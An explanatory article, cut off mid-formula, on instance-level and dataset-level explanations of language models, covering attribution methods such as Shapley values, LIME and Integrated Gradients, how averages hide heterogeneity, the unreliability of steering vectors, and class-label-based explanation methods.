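# Instance-level and dataset-level explanations of generative language models

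## What instance-level and dataset-level explanations are

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text, the prompt, and continues it. An instance-level explanation is an account of why the model gave a particular output to a particular input, while a dataset-level explanation is an account of what drives its outputs over a stated set of inputs. Much of the literature calls these local and global explanations. For instance, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) uses "local" for methods that explain individual predictions and "global" for methods that describe a model's average behaviour on a given dataset.

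Different people need the two kinds of explanation. Suppose a hospital uses a language model that reads a patient's notes and recommends further tests. A doctor wants to know which part of this patient's notes led to the recommendation, and an average over ten thousand other patients won't help much. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025), which describes an IBM toolkit for explaining language models, gives doctors in this position as an example of people who need an explanation. An auditor wants to know how much patients' age affected the recommendations across all the notes of the past year, which can't be learned from one case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes a similar distinction between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it.

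### How a language model produces text

Researchers designed many of the best-known explanation methods to explain classifiers, which take an input and return one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, has two labels, "spam" and "not spam", and computes the probability of each for every email.

A language model also has a fixed list, its vocabulary, but the entries are tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A selection rule then picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn in proportion to the probabilities. That token is added to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until a stopping point, such as a special end token. The tokens produced so far are called the generated prefix and, like the prompt, are input to the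 next prediction.

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked to translate "The dog is black" into French and produces "Le chien est noir". If each French word is one token and the model generates the four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.62.

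Each step is a classification over the vocabulary, as Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, with an input that grows by one token each time. A method built for classifiers can therefore explain the choice of "noir" without any change. It would need changes to explain the full answer, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about six billion billion four-token answers, and nobody has sorted them into labels.

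### Scoring the parts of one input

Feature attribution is the most common form of instance-level explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it narrowly as splitting a single prediction into contributions from each input feature. For text, the features are usually words, tokens or sentences. The method splits one number, $f(x)$, such as the probability of a label or the log-probability of a token, and gives each feature $i$ a score $\phi_i(x)$. The score is positive if the feature pushed $f(x)$ up and negative if it pushed $f(x)$ down.

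To see how the main methods work, suppose a classifier gives the film review "not bad" a 0.7 probability of being positive. It gives 0.4 to "not" alone, 0.1 to "bad" alone, and 0.5 to an empty review.

**Removing parts.** The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one word, runs the model again and records the drop in probability. Without "not" the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.6. Without "bad" it falls from 0.7 to 0.4, so "bad" scores 0.3. Here "bad" counts in favour of a positive review because "not" is also present.

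Shapley values also take account of what a word does in other company. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payout among players who cooperate. Here the words are the players. If $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

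The formula averages how much the output changes when word $i$ is added to the input, over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time. If "bad" is added first, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a change of −0.4. If it is added second, the change is +0.3. Its Shapley value is the average, −0.05. The same calculation gives 0.25 for "not". The two values add up to 0.2, the difference between the output for the full review (0.7) and the output for the empty one (0.5). The leave-one-out scores add up to 0.9 and have no such relation to the output.

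*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought several attribution methods together under the name SHAP. It showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: they account for the whole output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Computing them exactly requires considering every subset of the features. A text of 20 words has over a million subsets, so in practice software samples some of them.

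*Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies 26 methods, both local and global, that rely on removal. Each requires the analyst to decide what "absent" means, and its scores depend on that choice. An analyst could delete "bad", replace it with a fixed stand-in such as a blank, average over words drawn at random from other reviews, or average only over words that plausibly follow "not". Sarpong and Commey show that the last two options generally give different Shapley values unless the features are independent of one another.

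**Fitting a simple model.** LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, replaces the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right in the neighbourhood of a single input. It makes many altered copies of the text by deleting words at random, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum

$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if not. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit, and a cap on the number of words keeps the result readable. The weights $w_i$ are the explanation.

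With two words there are only four copies. Suppose each deletion halves a copy's weight in the fit. The best-fitting sum then gives 0.37 to "not" and 0.07 to "bad". It predicts 0.62 for the full review instead of the true 0.7, because a plain sum cannot reproduce the way the two words interact. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's coefficients become the Shapley values if the fit must match the full and the empty review exactly and the other copies get suitable weights. Here those values are 0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad".

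**Following gradients.** A neural network first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Unlike words, these numbers can change by small amounts, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes as each number does. However, the gradient at the input can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input increases, then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though increasing the input raised the output from 0 to 1.

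Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, for text often an embedding of all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, adding up gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores have a property called completeness. They add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

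$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

To apply this to "not bad", we represent "not" by a variable $a$ and "bad" by a variable $b$, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The function $f(a,b) = 0.5 - 0.1a - 0.4b + 0.7ab$ reproduces all four probabilities. On the straight path, both variables equal $\alpha$. The gradient for "not" is then $-0.1 + 0.7\alpha$, which averages 0.25 over the path, and the gradient for "bad" averages −0.05. These averages equal the Shapley values, but the agreement is special to this example. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally. They consider preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective.

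### From one case to many

Most dataset-level methods aggregate instance-level results into a single number or plot (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023, *RHALE*). The analyst first has to decide what counts as the same feature in different inputs. This is easy in a table of patients, where every row has a column for age. In free text, the shared feature might be the presence of the word "not", or the place in a standard form where the age appears.

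Given $n$ inputs $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$, the simplest summary is the mean score, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \phi_i(x^{(j)})$, which measures the feature's net effect on the output. If "not" scores 0.25 in "not bad" and −0.15 in "not good", its mean score is 0.05. The mean absolute score, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j |\phi_i(x^{(j)})|$, ignores the signs and measures how far the feature moves the output in either direction. In this example it is 0.20. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes the mean absolute and mean squared Shapley scores as the two most common global summaries. Neither measures how the individual scores spread around their average.

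Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define importance in a different way, as predictive power. Their method, SAGE, measures how much a feature helps the model to be right. Let $\ell$ be a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets further from the correct answer $Y$, and let $f_S$ be the model's prediction when it has only the features in $S$. The predictive power of $S$ is the average reduction in loss compared with having no features at all:

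$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr].$$

SAGE divides this quantity among the features using the Shapley formula. Each feature's share equals its Shapley value for the loss on each case, averaged over the dataset.

A feature's contribution to the SAGE average depends on the correct answer. With squared error as the loss, "not" in "not bad" contributes 0.305 if the reviewer meant to praise the film, but −0.195 if the reviewer meant to pan it, because the word then pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The model's output and the ordinary Shapley values are the same in both cases, so a feature can have a large mean absolute Shapley value and little predictive power.

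A dataset-level explanation can take forms other than an average. Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed a procedure that picks a small, varied set of cases and shows the explanation of each. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) combines the explanations of all the cases in a dataset to show a model's overall structure, and illustrates this with three medical datasets.

The two levels often complement each other. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out test posts correctly. LIME's explanation of a single post showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. A count over the training data then showed why. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

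### Input words and internal components

Researchers can also ask which parts of the model, rather than the input, produced an output. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) write $\phi_i(x)$ for the score of an input feature and $\gamma_k(x)$ for the score of an internal component, such as a neuron or layer. They show that perturbation, gradients and linear approximation can be used to compute both kinds of score.

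The distinction between studying a model's internal components and studying its input words is easy to confuse with the one between instance and dataset, partly because "global" is used for both. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a global explanation as a broad understanding of how a language model works overall, and includes probing, which tests what knowledge a model's internal states encode. But a study of either internal components or input words can cover a single prompt or a million.

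| | Parts of the input | Components inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| One case | The Shapley value of "not" in one review | The effect on one answer of switching off one neuron |
| Many cases | The mean absolute Shapley value of "not" over 1,000 reviews | A circuit built from scores averaged over 1,000 prompts |

An ablation switches off a component of the model, usually by setting its activity to zero or to its average value, to see how the output changes. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual way to find one. Researchers collect examples of a task, score every connection on each example, and average the scores. They then keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserves enough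 of the model's behaviour, generally at least 80%, when they ablate the rest. A circuit found this way is a dataset-level explanation in terms of components.

### Cases examined and cases not examined

Suppose the hospital's auditor computes the score of a patient's age in 400 sets of notes and finds a mean absolute score of 0.20. This mean summarizes those 400 cases by arithmetic alone, but applying it to all the notes the hospital handles is an inference that depends on how the auditor chose the 400. If they are a random sample and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.21. If they are the 400 cases that drew complaints, the interval doesn't apply to the rest of the notes.

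The claim can also extend beyond the model. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents a software package for measuring feature importance, distinguishes three things an analyst may want to know: what this particular trained model relies on, what models trained by the same procedure on fresh data would tend to rely on, and how the features relate to the outcome in the world. Whitehouse and colleagues study the third. They derive corrected estimates and confidence intervals for the average size of Shapley scores, which they say nobody had done before. The correction is needed because the true relation is unknown, and errors in the model used to approximate it bias the simple average.

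Each extension requires more evidence than the one before. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) makes the general point that an explanation of a model need not hold for the population, and that a pattern in the population need not be the causal mechanism. A random sample gives the auditor good evidence about how this model treats this hospital's notes, but not about whether age matters as much to the model's next version or whether age ought to matter to the choice of tests.

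## How an average over a dataset hides individual cases

An average score can be correct for a dataset and still describe none of the cases in it. Suppose a patient's age shifts a hospital's model towards more tests in half of the notes and, equally strongly, towards fewer in the other half. The mean score for age is then zero, although the score is not zero in any of the notes. Researchers call the spread of a feature's effects across individual cases heterogeneity. An average can hide it in at least three ways, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

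### Cancellation, dilution and mixture

Positive and negative effects can cancel out in an average. Suppose the word "urgent" appears in 100 prompts, with an effect on the model's output of +2 in 60 of them and −3 in the other 40. The mean effect is (60 × 2 − 40 × 3) / 100 = 0, so the word appears to do nothing, although it changed the output every time. Taking absolute values before averaging gives a mean effect of 2.4, which avoids the cancellation. The standard deviation, about 2.45, also shows that the individual effects were not all zero.

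Averaging dilutes the effect of a feature that has a strong effect in a few cases and none in the rest. Suppose the name of a rare drug has an effect of 5 in the 2 prompts out of 100 that mention it. Its average effect over all 100 prompts is 0.1, so it ranks below a standard heading with an effect of 0.2 in every prompt. Averaging absolute values gives the same ranking because none of the effects is negative. Squaring the effects before averaging gives large effects more weight and reverses the ranking, with a mean of 0.5 for the drug and 0.04 for the heading. But if the drug's effect were 1 instead of 5, its mean square would be 0.02 and it would rank second again.

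Mixture occurs when the model depends on different features in different cases. Suppose that in one dataset two features each score 1 in every prompt. In another dataset, the first feature scores 2 in half of the prompts and 0 in the rest, while the second scores 0 in that first half and 2 in the rest. Both features average 1 in both datasets, with or without absolute values, but the model uses the two features together in the first dataset and only one at a time in the second. Similarly, when researchers average the scores of a model's components to find a circuit, they may combine two mechanisms that never operate on the same prompt.

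| Effects over 100 prompts | Mean | Mean absolute value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 in 60, −3 in 40 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.45 |
| 5 in 2, 0 in 98 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 in all | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 in all | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 in 50, 0 in 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard deviation is a useful warning in all three situations, but it doesn't identify the problem. A feature with an effect of +0.8 in half of the prompts and −0.6 in the other half has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.7, the same values as for the rare drug. A plot of the full distribution shows the difference between the two.

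Plotting the full distribution of each feature's scores separately still doesn't show how the two features combine in individual prompts. Suppose both features scored 2 in the same 50 prompts and 0 in the other 50. Each plot would look the same as if each feature scored 2 in the 50 prompts where the other scored 0. The analyst has to compare the two scores prompt by prompt to see the difference. Their correlation is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

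Medical researchers who use SHAP often publish the distribution along with the average. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, which covers models for lung cancer, plots one point per patient for each feature but orders the features by mean absolute value. A rare but strong effect would appear as a few outlying points, probably far down the plot. *Secondary Prevention of AFAIS*, a plan for a study of models that predict recurrent stroke, also includes plots for all 28 pairs of eight features, showing how one feature's score changes when the other is present. These can reveal some mixtures of effects that separate plots would miss.

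### Measuring the spread and splitting the data

Statisticians call the misleading result of such averaging aggregation bias. Gkolemis and colleagues illustrate it with an outcome that depends on three features, each of which takes random values between −1 and 1:

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}[X_3 > 0] + \text{noise}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[X_3 > 0]$ equals 1 when $X_3$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The second feature therefore contributes $-5X_2$ when $X_3$ is negative and $5X_2$ when $X_3$ is positive. Both cases are equally common, so the average effect of $X_2$ is zero and a standard plot of average effects shows a flat line.

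Their method, RHALE, adds a measure of heterogeneity to the plot. It takes the slope of the model's output with respect to the feature in each case, then computes how far these slopes spread around their average. For a feature $x_s$ with the value $z$, the heterogeneity is the square root of

$$\sigma^2(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_s}(z, X_c) - \mu(z)\right)^2 \,\middle|\, X_s = z\right],$$

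where $X_c$ stands for all the other features and $\mu(z)$ is the average slope at $z$. For $X_2$ the slopes are −5 and 5, so the mean is 0 and the heterogeneity is 5. If a feature's effect doesn't depend on any other feature, its heterogeneity is zero.

The same example shows that the reverse does not hold. The sign of $X_2$'s effect depends on $X_3$. When $X_2$ is 0.5, moving $X_3$ from just below zero to just above it raises the output by 5. But the slope with respect to $X_3$ is zero on both sides of its threshold, so RHALE finds neither an average effect nor any heterogeneity. Gkolemis and colleagues take this as confirmation that $X_3$ is unrelated to the output. A measure based on slopes misses the jump and attributes the whole interaction to $X_2$.

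The spread is also hard to estimate from data because few cases share exactly the same value of a feature. The analyst has to group neighbouring values into bins, and wide bins can create a spread that isn't there. For example, the function $f(x) = x^2$ has slope $2x$, so every case with the same $x$ has the same slope and the true heterogeneity is zero. But in a bin that runs from 0 to 1, the slopes range from 0 to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Narrow bins avoid this error but contain few cases, which makes the estimates noisy. In the three-feature example, with 100 cases in 20 equal bins, the estimates were far from the true values of 0 and 5. RHALE, which sets bin widths automatically, put all the cases in a single bin, and its estimates were close to both true values.

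When an average hides a large spread, analysts can look for groups of cases in which the spread is small. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that does this for tables of data. The paper's main example is a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day is the most important feature. Its average curve moves the prediction by a typical 122 rentals, but individual cases differ from that curve by a typical 96. The package searches for conditions on the other features that reduce this spread. It first separates working days from days off, then divides the days off by temperature and the working days by year, which reduces the spread to 55. The separate curves make sense because working days have two commuting peaks, while days off have one leisure peak.

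Effector also measures how much of the variance in a model's predictions an explanation reproduces. For the network, one average curve per feature reproduces 70.3%, and the splits that Effector accepts raise this to 90.2%. Effector rejects a split that only describes the same interaction again through the other feature.

Modeling regional differences can also improve prediction. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) builds predictive models from such conditional curves. On held-out data from 24 real datasets, these models never did worse than models with a single curve per feature, so the extra curves captured more than quirks of the training sample.

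Splitting works well against cancellation and mixture if the right condition is available, but it is less suited to dilution. Effector keeps a split only if it adds at least one percentage point of explained variance, and the rare drug name accounts for a variance of only 0.49. If the model's output has a total variance of 100, a split that captures the drug's effect perfectly adds about half a point, so Effector rejects it. Splitting is also hard to apply to text because Effector's conditions refer to columns of a table, such as "working day = no", and prompts have no columns.

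### Steering vectors that push some prompts the wrong way

In language models, researchers have measured how much effects vary between individual cases most thoroughly for steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to shift its behaviour. If adding it makes the model more honest, for instance, they may conclude that the direction represents honesty. That conclusion is a dataset-level explanation in terms of the model's internals, and each new prompt tests it.

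The most common recipe, Contrastive Activation Addition, starts from questions with two answers, one that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example from a dataset on short-sighted choices: the model can have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The researcher runs the model on each question $x_i$ twice, once with the matching answer $y_i^+$ appended and once with the other answer $y_i^-$, and records the activations $a$ at one layer. The steering vector is the average difference over $N$ questions:

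$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\right].$$

Averaging therefore enters twice, first in building the vector and then in reporting its effect.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked at the effect of steering on each prompt separately. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. For each dataset they built seven steering vectors, one for each prompt format, using 250 questions per vector. Some formats included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and some included five worked examples. They tested each vector on 500 other questions.

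Their measure uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. For each test question, they subtracted the non-matching answer's logit from the matching answer's, with and without steering. The difference between the two results is the effect of steering on that question. A positive effect means steering made the desired answer more likely relative to the alternative.

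Averaged over all the datasets, steering had a positive effect for all seven formats. But this average doesn't show that 29% to 43% of the samples moved in the opposite direction. In individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. In the six datasets that responded worst, about half of the samples moved the wrong way, and for some formats even the mean was negative.

The study suggests that this happens because the vector is a poor summary of the differences it averages. Suppose two questions give the activation differences (3, 1) and (−1, 1), which average to (1, 1). The first difference points in nearly the same direction as the average (cosine similarity 0.89, where 1 means the same direction), while the second is at a right angle to it (cosine similarity 0). Braun and colleagues found that datasets in which the individual differences agreed more closely with the average had larger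 steering effects and fewer reversals. Steering also worked better where the activations for matching and non-matching answers formed two well-separated groups.

Collecting more data would not have solved the problem, because the average was already stable and was still wrong for many cases. Braun found that, for most datasets, about 150 questions were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one built from 500. The smaller samples came from the same 500 questions, which somewhat inflates the similarity. Still, in the joint study, vectors built from 200 or more questions were almost identical to one another.

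Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) first reported these reversals in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. In several of the 40 datasets they tested, almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way. In some datasets the effects formed two clusters, occasionally with one below zero, much like the opposing slopes in the RHALE example. Part of the variation came from a trivial detail, whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though the training questions balanced these options. In some datasets this explained a large part of the spread, so splitting the questions by answer label would have revealed much of what the average hid. In others, most of the spread remained unexplained.

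### Predicting where steering succeeds

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) presents a way to predict whether steering will work before anyone runs the full experiment. The method applies a model's final output step to its activations at an earlier layer and measures how often the correct answer already ranks first. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, this share predicted how strongly steering could change the output, with a rank correlation between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. But the concepts had to be comparable. In a collection with different prompt formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

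Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use the spread of the activations to judge whether their average is likely to work. They divide the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance of the activations within the two groups of answers:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}.$$

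Here $\mu$ is the steering vector and $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariance matrices of the two groups. A high ratio means the average difference is large compared with the variation around it. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steering success. It is still unknown whether good separation causes steering to succeed, since a third factor could produce both.

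Both measures predict which concepts or datasets will respond well on average, but not which prompts steering will fail on. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) predicted the outcome of steering for single cases of free-text generation. They produced 1.42 million steered texts by combining 150 concepts, such as "response contains emojis", with 50 prompts, three small models, two ways of building the vector and up to 45 steering strengths. Another language model labelled each text as a success, as steered too weakly to show the concept, or as steered so strongly that it no longer answered the prompt coherently. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 600 texts.

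Averaged over all strengths, steering succeeded in only 11% to 23% of cases, depending on the model and method. The average is low partly because the range of strengths that worked varied a great deal between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. Suppose steering works only at strength 2 for one prompt, only at 4 for another and only at 6 for a third. Each of these strengths then succeeds for one third of the prompts, although every prompt has a strength that works.

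Fan and colleagues predicted the outcome of each case by comparing the model's activations with and without steering over the first few tokens of the answer. They scored the predictor by macro-F1, which weights the three outcomes equally and has a maximum of 1. On concepts it had not seen in training, the predictor scored about 0.72 for one method of building the steering vector and 0.65 to 0.69 for the other. That is good enough to save computing time when searching for the right steering strength, but not to rely on in a single case. Successes were the hardest outcome to recognise, and the predictor mistook 20% to 37% of them for steering that was too weak.

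### Multiple-choice tests and generated text

Apart from the work of Fan and colleagues, the steering results so far come from tests in which the model responds with a single token, usually the label of one of two answers. This makes it easy to tell whether steering shifted the response in the intended direction. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that such tests don't represent real use, where the effect has to last through a whole response. Open-ended text also has no single position at which to measure the behaviour. A researcher could use the activations before the response begins, at its last token, or averaged over all its tokens.

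Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose steering strengths on multiple-choice questions and then applied them to 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours in four models. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, steering also worked as intended on the open-ended prompts. The average rating was 1.35 with steering against sycophancy, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. Steering against refusal lowered its average rating from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards refusal also lowered it, to 2.51. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the average rating from 1.86 to about 2.08.

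*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) likewise found that steering failed to express some traits in generated text, and that success on one task didn't always transfer to another. The share of reversals that Braun and colleagues measured might therefore be higher or lower in open-ended answers.

### Real differences and measurement noise

Measured effects can vary across prompts even when the true effect is the same in all of them. Suppose a feature has a true effect of 1 in every prompt, but the analyst measures it from one randomly sampled answer per prompt, which adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise will make about 31% of the measured effects negative. The share of reversals in the steering study is close to this, so it matters how the researchers measured the effects.

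*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance of a model's results into two parts. If $A$ is the result on question $x$ and $\varepsilon$ is the randomness in generating an answer, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathrm{Var}_x\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[A]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon(A)\bigr].$$

Measured effects vary partly because prompts really differ and partly because the model gives different answers to the same prompt. The analyst can reduce the second kind of variation by sampling several answers per prompt and averaging them. With 16 answers per prompt, the noise in the example falls from 2 to 0.5, and only about 2% of the measured effects are negative. If a third of the prompts truly had a clearly negative effect, about a third of the measured effects would stay negative however many answers the analyst sampled.

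Sampling several answers per prompt also lets an analyst estimate how much the prompts really differ. Suppose an analyst samples four answers per prompt, and the answers to a single prompt have a variance of 4. Noise then contributes 4 / 4 = 1 to the variance of the prompt averages. If those averages have a variance of 1.5, real differences between prompts account for the remaining 0.5, a standard deviation of about 0.7. With only one answer per prompt, the analyst cannot separate real differences from noise. This is a serious limitation because the noise can be large. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that when researchers compare two models question by question, the noise from sampling answers is typically larger than the variation between questions.

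Sampling noise cannot explain the reversals that Braun and colleagues found, because they read the logits directly instead of sampling an answer. Running the same prompt again would give essentially the same result. But that result can still depend on irrelevant details of the prompt, as the effect of the answer labels shows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt wording as a separate source of variance, alongside the items tested and the remaining noise. It also allows for interactions, such as a wording that affects only some items. To find out whether steering really backfires on a particular question, a researcher would need to ask the question in several equivalent forms, with the answers in both orders.

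### The case for averages

The same noise is a good reason to use averages. In the example with a true effect of 1 and noise of 2, a single measurement is nearly useless, but the mean of 100 prompts has a standard error of only 0.2. Averages can also be very reproducible. Raj selected 109 steering interventions by their performance on one set of multiple-choice questions and then tested them on another. The mean gain in the probability of the desired answer was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second. It hardly dropped, even though the selection favoured interventions that happened to do well on the first set.

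A reproducible mean can still hide reversals. An average gain of 0.124 could come from every prompt gaining 0.124, or from 70% gaining 0.30 and 30% losing about 0.29, and either pattern could recur on a second set of questions. The solution is often to compute a second average, such as the share of samples that moved the wrong way, which is the mean of a value set to 1 for a reversal and 0 otherwise. Measuring this share revealed the problem with steering vectors, because a single reversal could not have shown how common reversals were.

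Averages also protect against cherry-picking. An analyst who presents only the two prompts that mention the rare drug can make its name look like the main influence on the model, whereas an average over all 100 prompts gives those two only 2% of the weight. Choosing some examples at random offers similar protection. *Secondary Prevention of AFAIS* describes a plan to explain 20 predictions from each model, 10 of them random and 10 chosen because they are borderline, wrong or otherwise of special interest. But if an effect occurs in 2% of cases, a random sample of 10 will miss it about 82% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 149 cases.

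## What a class label gives an explanation method, and what open-ended text lacks

The main remedy for a misleading average is to sort cases into groups, and one way to sort a classifier's cases is by the label it predicts. A class-based method is an explanation method that needs a fixed, finite set of output labels. It uses the label to define the number to explain, to group cases, and to test whether the explanation succeeded. Open-ended text has no such label, so the analyst has to find another way to do each of these.

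### The three jobs of a label

For a classifier, the number that an attribution method splits up is usually $\log p(c \mid x)$, the log-probability of label $c$ given input $x$. HEDGE, which Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) introduced in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, uses a margin instead. It scores a word or phrase $s$ by the model's output for the predicted label $\hat{y}$ minus its highest output for any other label:

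$$\psi(s) = f_{\hat{y}}(s) - \max_{c \neq \hat{y}} f_c(s).$$

If the classifier labels the review "not bad" positive with probability 0.7, the margin for the whole phrase is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. On its own, "not" has a margin of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and "bad" has a margin of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The phrase supports the label although neither word does alone, which is why HEDGE looks for words that interact. The maximum in the formula runs over every other label. With two labels there is only one other, so the maximum is easy to compute, but it would be impossible to compute over every paragraph a model could write.

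Labels also let an analyst combine scores from different texts. "Positive" means the same thing in every review, so the analyst can average a word's scores over many reviews and list the top words for the positive class. SHAP's *Emotion classification multiclass example* ranks words in this way for a model with six labels: joy, sadness, anger, fear, love and surprise. Each word in a sentence gets a separate score for each emotion.

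Class labels can also be used to organize the features inside a model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, each ideally representing one concept. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The autoencoder had 6,144 features, too many to inspect one by one, so their tool ranks them by label. If an analyst selects "Business" as the predicted label and "Sci/Tech" as the true one, the tool lists the features most closely associated with that mistake first. Five doctoral students who tried the tool found the rankings helpful, but the short text snippets it displayed sometimes left them unsure whether the model or the supposedly true label was wrong.

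Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, use labels while training the autoencoder. Their method learns features and also a table of how strongly each feature belongs to each class. An input's score for a class is roughly the share of its active features that belong to that class. If an image activates 40 features and 30 of them belong to "Siamese cat", the score is 0.75. Training raises the score of the correct class, so the method needs labels to identify that class. The researchers tested it on labelled photographs rather than text.

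Finally, a label provides a test. A counterfactual is a minimally edited input that changes the model's prediction. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, have a language model edit a text until a classifier gives it a chosen target label. After each failed attempt the editing model receives feedback, such as a list of the words with the highest SHAP scores, and tries again. The label tells the program when to stop. It also gives a measure of success over $N$ texts, the label flipping rate:

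$$\text{LFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\bigl[M(x_i) \neq M(\tilde{x}_i)\bigr],$$

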